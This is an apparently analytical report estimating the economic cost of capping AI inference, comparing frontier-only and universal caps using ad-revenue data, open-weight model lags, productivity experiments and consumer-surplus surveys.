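| Q4 2025 | New run-time model on Instagram | 3% higher conversion rate |
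| Q1 2026 | Run-time model extended to purchases on other sites | 1.6% higher conversion rate |
| Q2 2026 | GEM, user histories and better models of users | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

Multiplying these gains together would be a mistake because some of the upgrades overlap. Sources also disagree about which upgrade produced the gains of 5% and 3%. BestMediaInfo credits GEM, while AdExchanger credits Andromeda. In August 2026, a week after the earnings call where Meta reported 15.7%, its engineers reported a cumulative gain of 3% in Facebook conversions. The two figures must cover different changes or periods.

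Meta doesn't describe how it ran the tests, and the results measure conversions, such as purchases, rather than Meta's advertising revenue. Some of those purchases would have happened without the ads, which is why Meta offers advertisers a separate feature that aims only for additional purchases. If revenue rose in proportion to conversions, a 3% gain across all of Meta's ads would be worth about $1.8 billion a quarter at current sales, and a 15.7% gain would be worth about $8.6 billion, or half of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. The $8.6 billion estimate is too high because Meta reported the 15.7% gain only for Facebook.

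Sales growth doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Meta's average price per ad rose 12% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which Li attributed to better ad performance but also to exchange rates and a stronger economy.

Every test in the table compares a new AI model with an older one, but a universal cap of zero would remove both. The resulting loss should be much larger than the gain from any single upgrade. A loss of 27% of Meta's ad revenue would equal everything Anthropic earned in the third quarter. The true share is unknown, so the calculations below start from an assumed 25% and then test much lower and higher values.

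A partial cap would probably do far less damage. Meta's engineers found that each doubling of computing improves prediction accuracy by roughly the same amount, so halving it would undo only one doubling. In late 2025 Meta doubled the number of chips training GEM and changed the design of its models, which together raised Facebook ad clicks by 3.5%. If inference follows a similar pattern, halving Meta's ad-ranking computing might reduce its ad revenue by only a few per cent.

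Google's advertising business is even larger than Meta's. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $265 billion in ad revenue for 2024, compared with about $161 billion for Meta. The Meta figure is calculated from the 2025 total of $196.2 billion and the 22% growth given in PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains*. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015, including for search and translation. But when someone types "plumber in Leeds", it is already clear what they want, so search ads would keep much of their value if Google matched them to the words of the search without AI. AI therefore probably adds a smaller share of revenue to search ads than to ads on Instagram.

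Lost ad revenue also overstates the loss to society, because advertisers would keep the money, although some would find fewer customers. People who use the apps might also lose something that revenue does not measure, because they pay nothing. Meta reports that its largest single improvement to Reels ranking increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. But more sessions do not necessarily make people better off. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. An estimate of consumer surplus should therefore not count extra time in the app as a benefit without other evidence.

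### Fraud checks, scans, cars and proteins

Specialised AI systems often save money or time without earning any AI revenue. Suppose criminals attempt $1 million of card fraud at a bank each month, and an AI model stops 70% of it, while fixed rules would stop 40%. Without the model, the bank and its customers would lose another $300,000 a month, but AI revenue figures would not include that loss.

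The size of the loss depends mainly on what people can do instead. Doctors can read scans without an image-recognition model, but patients may wait longer and doctors may miss more. A driverless taxi cannot run without AI, because its computer has to interpret the road continuously. The company would have to hire drivers or stop the service.

The effect of losing AI translation and speech recognition would vary more between users. Meta says hundreds of millions of people watch AI-dubbed videos every day, in nine languages. Without dubbing, some could read existing subtitles, while others would not watch at all. For a deaf person who relies on live captions, speech recognition could be worth much more than the price of the app.

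Protein-structure prediction is unusual because researchers can keep using old results. A public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, produced by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system. A ban on inference would leave the database in place but stop predictions for newly designed proteins. The immediate loss would be large for a biologist designing new drugs, but small for one looking up a known protein.

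### Models people run themselves

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer do not pay for each answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) explains how a computer with Apple's M4 Max chip can run a 70-billion-parameter model at ten or eleven tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to hold a conversation. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 38 gigabytes. The computer has to read all of it for every token, and the chip reads 400 gigabytes a second.

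When people run an AI model on their own computer, the only sales are of the computer and the electricity. Meta and Apple, for example, have announced that developers can run Meta's Muse Spark Open on a Mac Studio without a cloud service, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Apple records the sale of the computer, but nobody records a sale when the model answers a question. Speech recognition and photo sorting on a phone bring in no separate revenue either, because the buyer paid for them as part of the phone.

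Download counts show which models interest people, but not how much they use them. One person may download a model and try it for ten minutes. A company may download it once and serve 10,000 employees, or its automated tests may download a new copy every night. Surveys can show how many people or firms run their own models, and perhaps what for. They are less reliable for phones, since many people do not know which features use AI or where the computing happens. Neither method measures how many tokens the models process or what that use is worth.

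Data from hosted services cannot fill this gap. The study of OpenRouter's traffic found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Mozilla.ai, an AI company, objects in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that such models are designed to run on ordinary processors and home graphics cards, where OpenRouter cannot count them. So the decline may mean only that fewer people pay someone else to run small models.

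Mozilla.ai is right about the limits of the data, but it gives no usage figures of its own. It calls wide local use "highly probable" and recommends its own monitoring platform, which would count only people who choose to connect to it. Its objection gives good reason to distrust OpenRouter's figures for small models, but it does not show that local use is large.

Even heavy local use would amount to little in dollars. If 10 million people each generated 20,000 tokens a day on their own machines, they would produce 73 trillion tokens a year, nearly three-quarters of the total in the OpenRouter study. At 20 cents per million tokens, the 2024 price of a hosted model with 8 billion parameters, those tokens would cost about $15 million.

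The $15 million is a fair measure of the loss if hosted small models remain available and users don't mind sending them their data. A hospital or law firm that keeps its records off other companies' machines might mind a great deal. A complete universal cap would leave users no hosted service to switch to, so they would lose the full value they got from local AI, which could be many times $15 million.

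### What "all AI inference" could mean

A law could define "all AI inference" as inference on any AI accelerator (a specialised chip such as a GPU). It could also cover only accelerators in data centres above a certain size, or only generative models, which produce text, images or other content. No published source appears to divide computing or value this way, so the next two tables show how an estimate of that division would work.

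The computing shares are assumptions. The estimate values generative models in large data centres at twice Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $34 billion. For ads and search, it adds Meta's third-quarter ad revenue to a quarter of Google's 2024 ad revenue and assumes that AI contributes 25% of the total, or about $32 billion. It assumes that everything else together makes up 15% of value. The estimate leaves out consumer surplus.

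| Type of inference | Share of computing | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Generative models in large data centres | 60% | 44% |
| Ads, feeds and search in large data centres | 25% | 41% |
| Other specialised models in large data centres | 5% | 5% |
| Generative models on small servers and personal devices | 4% | 3% |
| Specialised models on small servers, devices and vehicles | 6% | 7% |

The next table adds up the types of inference that each definition covers. It also shows how the value shares change if AI adds only 5% of Meta's and Google's ad revenue, or all of it.

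| Definition | Computing covered | Value covered if AI adds 5% of ad revenue | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accelerators in large data centres | 90% | 85% | 90% | 96% |
| Generative models only | 64% | 70% | 47% | 21% |

A complete ban costs the most if it covers all accelerators, because that definition includes everything in the other two. On these assumptions, exempting small operators makes little difference. Exempting everything except generative models could remove from about a third to four-fifths of the value covered, mostly because of advertising.

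Even a limit on all accelerators would leave some AI running. Mozilla.ai points out that small models work on ordinary processors, and many fraud checks do too. A limit covering only large data centres would cost somewhat less than its share suggests, because some users could move to their own machines.

The line between generative AI and other AI is less clear than it looks. Meta's newer ad system, the Meta Generative Recommender, uses language models to predict the best ad for each person instead of scoring every possible ad separately. A regulator would have to decide whether choosing an existing ad counts as generating content. If all ad, feed and search ranking counted as generative, the definition would cover 89% of computing and 88% of value in the middle case, instead of 64% and 47%.

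A partial cap can cost less under the broad definition, because owners can drop their least valuable uses first, as the imaginary provider did. Suppose the government wants to remove 20 of 100 units of computing and lets owners trade allowances. If the cap covers only generative models, all 20 units have to come from those models, even when some other use is worth less. But if the government instead cuts 20% of whatever is covered, the broad definition removes 20 units and the generative one only about 13, so the broad definition could again cost more.

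## What users lose when they must use a smaller or open-weight model

Under a frontier-only cap, users lose the difference in performance between a frontier model and the best model they are still allowed to use. How much they lose depends on the task. They may lose almost nothing when summarizing a meeting, but most of the value when an AI agent works alone on a job for many hours.

### One task in numbers

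Suppose a company uses a frontier model to review 1,000 contracts a month (all numbers here are invented). Each review saves $50 of a lawyer's time compared with reading the contract unaided, and the tokens cost $2. A permitted model would save only $40 per contract, because the lawyer has to correct more mistakes, but its tokens cost $0.20. After a frontier-only cap, the company moves 700 reviews to the permitted model, and lawyers read the other 300 contracts unaided because they are too important to trust to that model.

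| | Before | Frontier-only cap | Universal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with AI | 1,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Lawyers' time saved | $50,000 | $28,000 | $0 |
| Cost of tokens | $2,000 | $140 | $0 |
| Net benefit | $48,000 | $27,860 | $0 |
| Loss from the cap | – | $20,140 | $48,000 |

The diversion share is 70%, since 700 of the 1,000 blocked reviews move to another model. The retained value is $40 ÷ $50, or 80%. Together they give the fraction of value that the cap destroys:

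Value lost = 1 − diversion share × retained value = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

Cheaper tokens reduce the company's loss slightly, to 42% of what a universal cap would cost it.

The $50 is the saving compared with working without AI. If the company instead counted the full value of a reviewed contract, the permitted model would seem to retain nearly all of it, because a lawyer could have produced most of that value without AI.

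The retained value must also be measured only on tasks that move to the permitted model. Suppose that model would save nothing on the 300 important contracts. Its average saving over all 1,000 would then be $28, or 56% of the frontier model's. That average already includes the 300 lost reviews, so multiplying it by the diversion share of 70% would count them twice and understate the surviving value as 39%.

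### How far behind the permitted models are

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average, the open-weight model was four months behind, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

The four-month lag is a generous estimate for open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated scores many times on resampled test results and treated an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the reruns. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

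Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Leading developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models. The second reason matters less for a cap on inference, because customers already have no access to those models.

Other measures give similar lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' index and found that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The newsletter Interconnects reports that the gap on Epoch AI's index has ranged from roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It objects that such tests give every model the same simple tools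 and a fixed budget of tokens. People who pay for coding help mostly use products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in those products. The gap customers notice could therefore be different.

The lag between open-weight and frontier models is only a rough guide to what users would lose under a cap, because the cap's threshold determines which models remain available. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from late May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, 159.4.

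| Threshold (FLOP) | A strong model that might remain | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Gemini 3.5 Flash, if Google trained it with less than 10²⁶ | 156.3 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | Kimi K2.6, if the cap covers Gemini 3.5 Flash | 151.6 | 8 |
| 10²⁵ | Kimi K2.5 (estimated at 5.8 × 10²⁴) | 148.2 | 11 |
| 10²⁴ | Gemma 2 9B (4.3 × 10²³) | 119.5 | 40 |

The gaps for the two lower thresholds are probably overestimates. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K2.6 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, in which case the gap at that threshold would be 8 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b falls below 10²⁴ and is a year newer than Gemma 2 9B, but it has no score on the index. Still, Gemma 2 9B scores below the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so a cap at 10²⁴ could plausibly leave users with models years behind the frontier.

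A cap based on training compute can also leave users with a good substitute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 scores 147.4. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 about six months later, after using roughly a ninetieth of the compute, and it scores slightly higher, though the difference is well within the margin of error. A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would have removed Grok 4 and left a model about as good.

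### Short tasks and long ones

A lag in months can hide large differences between tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on cyber attacks of different lengths. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

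AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyber attacks even when it came out.

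AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence, since it had only a few. It also cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

The gaps are probably larger on long tasks partly because errors compound. Suppose a frontier model gets each step right 99% of the time and a permitted model 97%, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The last column shows the permitted model's chance of finishing divided by the frontier model's, which is the retained value if an unfinished task is worth nothing.

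| Steps | Frontier model finishes | Permitted model finishes | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 13% |

Real agents can notice and undo some of their own mistakes, so the table exaggerates. Regular checks also make a large difference. Suppose a test after every ten steps shows whether the work so far is correct, and the model redoes those ten steps if the test fails. Both models then eventually finish all 100 steps. The permitted model needs an average of 1.36 attempts per block of ten steps and the frontier model 1.11, so switching means about 23% more computation per task. If the permitted model's tokens cost a tenth as much, its user would save money, though the work might take longer.

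Programmers can often test a model's work by running the code, but a company that asks an agent to plan an acquisition has no such test. How much users lose on a long task with a smaller or open-weight model therefore depends on how easily someone can check the intermediate results, as well as on the models themselves.

On tasks that both models can do, the weaker one may be the better buy. AISI compared pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user with only such tasks would gain from switching, apart from the effort it takes.

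Open-weight models trail well behind the best closed models on some of the hardest tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber attacks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not manage the hardest kinds of exploit, according to The Decoder.

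Newer results suggest that open-weight models trail the best models by roughly six or seven months in specialised abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber skills. It also describes a test in which models look at photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. If the improvement was steady, that lag equalled about 36 percentage points. Users lose far more from the same lag when an ability is improving that quickly than when the best models have stopped getting better at it.

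These tests do not measure what customers would pay for. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, is more optimistic about the open-weight models' commercial value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. By contrast, it says, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The claim about GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 is compatible with a wide range of estimates of the value users would retain, but it is hard to reconcile with an estimate near zero for programming as a whole.

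### Paid work with older and newer models

Productivity experiments come closer to measuring economic value. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform, and randomly assigned each to one of 13 language models or to no AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing an experiment and evaluating supplier contracts. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if an experienced professional graded the work 5 or higher out of 7.

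People with any of the models earned 81% more base pay per minute than people without AI, because they finished faster. Each year of progress in frontier models cut the time per task by about 8%.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how much of a frontier model's value an older model retains. If a worker with a frontier model finishes 1.81 tasks in the time an unaided worker needs for one, a worker with a model from a year earlier would finish about 1.67. The gain over unaided work falls from 0.81 to 0.67, so the older model retains about 82% of the value. For a lag of four months, the same calculation gives about 94%. Both figures are approximate because the 81% gain is an average over all 13 models, including some old ones.

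Merali also estimated the effect of training compute alone, which matters more for a compute threshold. Ten times as much compute was associated with about a 6% reduction in time, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). His earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), found a larger effect in an experiment where 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. Ten times the compute raised their earnings per minute by 16.1%, so using a model with a tenth of the compute would cut earnings per minute by about 14%. Less skilled translators gained four times as much from larger models as more skilled ones, so they would presumably lose the most from a cap.

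Merali graded the quality of what the models produced on their own. Ten times the compute raised the grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.35 on average, no matter how powerful the model was. They improved the drafts of weak models and made the drafts of the strongest ones worse.

Under a frontier-only cap, a company whose employees rewrite AI output might therefore lose little quality, while one that uses the output directly would lose more. On Merali's estimate, moving from a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to one with 10²⁵ would lower the grade by about 0.75 points, which could make acceptable work unacceptable. The retained value should fall as companies use more AI output unedited.

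For tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the yearly improvement was only about 4.8% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants used an ordinary chat window, and the models could not operate the software themselves. People therefore did most of the steps, which probably hid much of the difference between models. Merali acknowledges that the design may understate what AI can do on these tasks, so the result is weak evidence against the argument that long tasks widen the gap. His experiments support the view that users of a weaker model keep much of the value for short work with a person in charge, but they provide little evidence about agents that work alone.

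### Why buyers stay with expensive models

Buyers' choices seem to suggest that the gap matters more than test scores indicate. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. If customers could save 90% without losing anything, more of them would presumably have switched.

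But users can have good reason to pay much more for a slightly better model. Suppose a frontier model saves a programmer an hour worth $75 and costs $2 in tokens, while a permitted model saves 57 minutes and costs $0.20. Switching to the permitted model would save $1.80 in tokens but lose $3.75 of the programmer's time, so the frontier model is worth ten times the price. If a cap removed it, the programmer would lose $1.95 out of a net benefit of $73, or less than 3%. When users keep paying for an expensive model, we can infer that they value the difference at more than the extra price, but not that they would lose most of the benefit without it.

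*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers used Sonnet about one and a half times as much.

Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, so those figures reflect differences in quality as well as price. If one model's price fell and nothing else changed, its usage would probably rise by more than 0.7% for every 10% cut.

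Demirer and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing companies that serve the same model and change their prices from day to day. Because the model is the same, quality matters less, although the companies still differ in speed and reliability. When one of them cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by slightly more than 10%. That is less than one might expect for a nearly identical product, which suggests that many customers do not look for the cheapest supplier every day.

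Both estimates measure price sensitivity, or how many customers leave when a model becomes more expensive. They don't show the diversion share, which is the fraction of those customers who move to another model rather than stop using one. A cap also removes many models at once, so a customer's second and third choices may disappear along with the first.

New model releases are better evidence of what users would switch to if they lost a model, because customers would often go back to the one they used before. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took users mainly from older Sonnets and hardly affected other companies' models. If a cap removed only the newest Sonnet, most of its users would probably return to an older one. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would remove several generations of Sonnet at once, so these users would have to choose a model they had not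 chosen before.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not visibly take users from other models and seemed to enlarge the market instead. Use that began only when a particular model appeared might end when that model disappears, or it might have grown into something another model could now do.

How much users lose also depends on the kind of work they do. In Demirer and colleagues' data, programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated role-play and translation. When use is ranked by model intelligence, even the models at the 90th percentile were well below the best available. Most tokens therefore already go to models that a high threshold would not restrict. The frontier tokens that a cap would block come disproportionately from people who had cheaper options but wanted a better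 model.

Companies also seem to want more capability as it gets cheaper. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the blogger asator quotes a later version of the paper, which found that the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. If older models were good enough, companies could have kept using them and saved money.

Many customers have built their software around one model, written instructions that suit it and learned which mistakes to expect, which may also keep them from switching. By mid-2025, about half of the firms in the Azure data used more than one model in a given month, but most of those put over 90% of their usage on a single one. MIT Sloan reports that the economist Frank Nagle accepts that switching costs can be significant and vary greatly between users, though his estimate of the savings from open-weight models leaves them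 out.

Aubakirova and colleagues report that the first model to solve a difficult problem for a customer often keeps that customer, even after better models appear. Among people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40% were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. But even the most loyal groups changed models often, so habit probably would not stop many people from switching under a cap.

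The market as a whole changes just as fast. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. The open-weight share of tokens there has roughly doubled since late 2025. Switching models would therefore mainly be a problem in the first weeks or months of a cap. If the government announced the cap six months ahead, most customers could test a replacement before they needed it.

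### What happened when Claude Fable 5 disappeared

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came close to a real frontier-only cap. *Claude Fable 5 is back* (Kharisma, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the model off worldwide on 12 June, the Commerce Department lifted its order on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 stayed available throughout, as the AI tools blog Remote OpenClaw reported at the time.

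There appear to be no published figures on what Fable 5's users did during those 18 days, and Anthropic's accounts contain only a hint. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although Fable 5 was on sale for only about three days of it, so customers were evidently willing to spend heavily on the models just below the best one. Growth slowed once Fable 5 was back, but the chip shortage could explain that.

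Even good data on the suspension would have limited value for estimating the effects of a cap. Few customers could have come to depend on the model within three days, and many probably expected it to return. They could also switch to other frontier models, including Opus 4.8, which a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would almost certainly have removed as well.

Events after the suspension may be more informative. Most paid plans let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for the model from 8 July. Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic extended the included access to 12 July after a backlash online. Some subscribers clearly noticed the difference between Fable 5 and the other Claude models. The share of subscribers who then paid extra would directly measure how many valued the difference at more than its price, but Anthropic does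 not seem to have published that figure.

Anthropic can also automatically switch a conversation to a different Claude model when a safeguard blocks a request to Fable 5, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A provider could do the same under a frontier-only cap if it had a permitted model to offer. Nearly all chatbot use might then move to that model on the first day, without users choosing anything. The diversion share would start close to 100% by tokens, then fall as some people found the answers worse and gradually stopped asking. An estimate made in the first week of a cap could therefore be too high for chatbots and too low for companies that have to rebuild their own software.

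Restricted releases provide even less evidence of how users respond to losing a model. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations, and OpenAI limits access to the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. Most people outside those groups never had access, so there is no earlier usage to compare with. In an outage, users do lose a model they rely on, but they expect it back within hours, and many will wait. Their waiting would appear in usage data as lost use, even if they would have switched to another model during a longer ban.

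### Ranges by type of task

The ranges below are judgements informed by the experiments and calculations above. They assume that the best permitted model is four to eight months behind the frontier and that users have had several months to adapt. The last column multiplies the two low values together, and likewise the two high values.

| Type of task | Diversion share | Retained value | Value that survives |
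|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and casual conversation | 90–100% | 90–100% | 81–100% |
| Short professional work that a person checks | 85–95% | 80–95% | 68–90% |
| Programming with automatic tests | 80–95% | 60–90% | 48–86% |
| Long tasks with little supervision | 40–80% | 15–60% | 6–48% |
| Tasks at the limit of what frontier models can do | 0–30% | 0–20% | 0–6% |

The range for short professional work has the best support, because Merali's experiments measured something close to it. The range for programming relies on the calculation with regular checks and on SemiAnalysis' view of the newest open-weight models. The range for long tasks comes mostly from calculating how errors compound, with some support from AISI's simulated network. A trial that gave companies different models for real projects lasting days or weeks would improve this last range more than further benchmark scores would.

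The ranges best fit a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10²⁵, the lower halves of the ranges are more realistic, since that threshold would probably remove Kimi K3.1 Pro and perhaps other leading open-weight models. At 10²⁴, only summaries and casual conversation would stay near their ranges, and agents that work for hours might become nearly useless.

The average share of value that survives also depends on what people use frontier models for. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, though chatbot subscribers probably have more varied uses. The estimate here assumes that summaries and conversation make up 10% of the value of frontier use, short professional work 25%, programming 35%, long unsupervised tasks 20% and tasks at the limit of the models' abilities 10%. With this mix, between 43% and 73% of the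 value survives. The midpoints of the ranges give 56%, which corresponds to a diversion share of about 76% and a retained value of about 74%.

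## Calculating the cost of each cap

Based on the estimates collected so far, a complete ban on serving frontier models would cost Americans about $60 billion a year in lost consumer surplus, and a ban on all AI inference would cost about $320 billion. Both figures are rough, and the second depends heavily on an assumption about the value of AI outside chatbots. A cap on all inference can also become the less costly option if the government cares about total computing instead of the use of frontier models.

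### When the cut falls evenly

Suppose providers meet a cap by shrinking every customer's allowance by the same fraction, cutting valuable and trivial uses equally. The calculation then requires six quantities. The example values are invented, and surplus is in billions of dollars a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_F | Surplus from frontier models | 80 |
| S_N | Surplus from language models below the threshold | 20 |
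| S_O | Surplus from other AI, such as ad ranking and fraud checks | 60 |
| c | Fraction of the covered use that the cap removes | 0.5 |
| D | Diversion share | 0.7 |
| r | Retained value | 0.8 |

A frontier-only cap removes a fraction *c* of the surplus from frontier models, and users recover *D* × *r* of that by switching:

Loss from a frontier-only cap = c × S_F × (1 − D × r)

A universal cap removes the same fraction of everything:

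Loss from a universal cap = c × (S_F + S_N + S_O)

In the example, the frontier-only cap removes $40 billion of surplus. Users recover 56% of it (0.7 × 0.8), which leaves a loss of $17.6 billion. The universal cap removes half of $160 billion, so it costs $80 billion, about four and a half times as much.

The frontier-only formula assumes that the permitted models have enough capacity for everyone who switches and that their prices stay the same. The universal formula has no term for switching because the cap leaves no spare capacity on smaller models. If the government counts FLOP, this slightly overstates the loss. The imaginary provider's Medium model needs a quarter as much computing per token as Large, so some users would switch to it to get more tokens from their allowance, and the loss would be somewhat below $80 billion.

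### When the least valuable uses go first

If providers raise prices instead of shrinking allowances, users give up whatever is no longer worth the money. Suppose there are 100 uses, and the surplus, meaning a use's value beyond its price, falls steadily from $100 for the best to almost nothing for the worst, for a total of about $5,000. A 10% cut spread evenly across the uses costs about $500. Dropping only the ten least valuable uses costs about $50, because none of them has a surplus of more than about $10.

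Economists call this pattern linear demand, since a graph of price against quantity is a straight line. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026), a proposal for selling spare AI capacity, describes it as a common choice in the pricing of cloud computing. Under linear demand, removing the least valuable fraction *c* of uses destroys only *c*² of the surplus:

Loss before switching = c² × S

A 10% cut then costs 1% of the surplus, and a 50% cut costs 25%. In the example, the frontier-only cap costs 0.25 × 80 × 0.44, or $8.8 billion. The universal cap costs $40 billion if it halves each kind of AI use. Both losses are half as large as before, so their ratio is unchanged. The $8.8 billion is probably too high, because the least valuable frontier uses are often simple jobs that a smaller model does almost as well.

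Real valuations are much more uneven than linear demand implies. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average valuation was $124.50 a month, but the median was only $11.48. The half of users with the lowest valuations can therefore account for at most 4.6% of the total surplus (0.5 × 11.48 ÷ 124.50), compared with 25% under linear demand. Fitting the same kind of curve the researchers used to the average and median gives a share of about 1%.

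A cap that halved chatbot computing would cost far more than 1%. In the survey, how often people use AI was the strongest predictor of how much they value it, so the half who care least probably account for much less than half of the computing, and the cap would have to reach some heavy users too. Heavy users could drop some trivial uses, but the survey measured the value of access as a whole, not of single requests. The *c*² rule is a reasonable middle assumption for a partial cap that works through prices.

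### How much surplus there is to lose

The best available totals come from one group of researchers and cover American users of AI chatbots. The 2024 total is from an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Three later surveys give higher totals.

| Date | Average value per user per month | Median | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
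| 2024 | $98 | – | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly lower than in March | – | At least 122 million (calculated) | $183 billion |

The 2024 and July 2025 totals use the same monthly average, so the increase between them comes entirely from the number of users. The latest increase also comes from new users. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026. Later adopters may value AI less, or the drop may be noise in the survey.

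The average value in each survey is the area under a fitted curve that shows what share of people would refuse each payment, up to $500, to give up AI. Subscribers who gave up AI would also save the subscription fee and should account for that when answering, so the average is already net of what people pay.

The $500 cut-off is the most important weakness. If the 12% of March respondents who refused that amount would have wanted $1,500 on average, the mean would rise by $120 (0.12 × $1,000), and the total surplus would nearly double. But people may refuse a hypothetical $500 that they would accept if the money were real.

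Other choices make the totals underestimate the cost of a cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only users aged 18 to 64. They also note that people might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to go without AI for a year. People can put off a task for a month, but a permanent cap would force them to change how they work.

The surveys also leave out the profits of AI companies, most of the gains of firms that use AI, and everyone outside the United States. An estimate based on them therefore measures what American chatbot users would lose.

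### The two caps in dollars

The calculation below uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the $183 billion estimate for July 2026.

| Input | Low | Working | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot surplus, S_F + S_N | $183 billion | $183 billion | $183 billion | Estimated from a survey |
| Frontier share of that surplus | 16% | 75% | 97% | Assumed equal to the estimated revenue share |
| Share of value lost after switching, 1 − D × r | 27% | 44% | 57% | Judgement |
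| Surplus from other AI, S_O | $80 billion | $140 billion | $210 billion | Assumed |

The figures for other AI come from the earlier division of value between generative models and everything else. If AI adds 5% of Meta's and Google's ad revenue, other AI is worth about 0.43 times as much as generative AI, and if it adds 25%, about 1.13 times as much. Multiplying $183 billion by these ratios gives roughly $80 billion and $210 billion. This assumes that other AI creates as much surplus per dollar of value as chatbots do, which is doubtful for advertising, so the 25% case serves as the high value instead of the middle one.

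The next table gives the yearly cost of each cap, with the low-to-high range in brackets.

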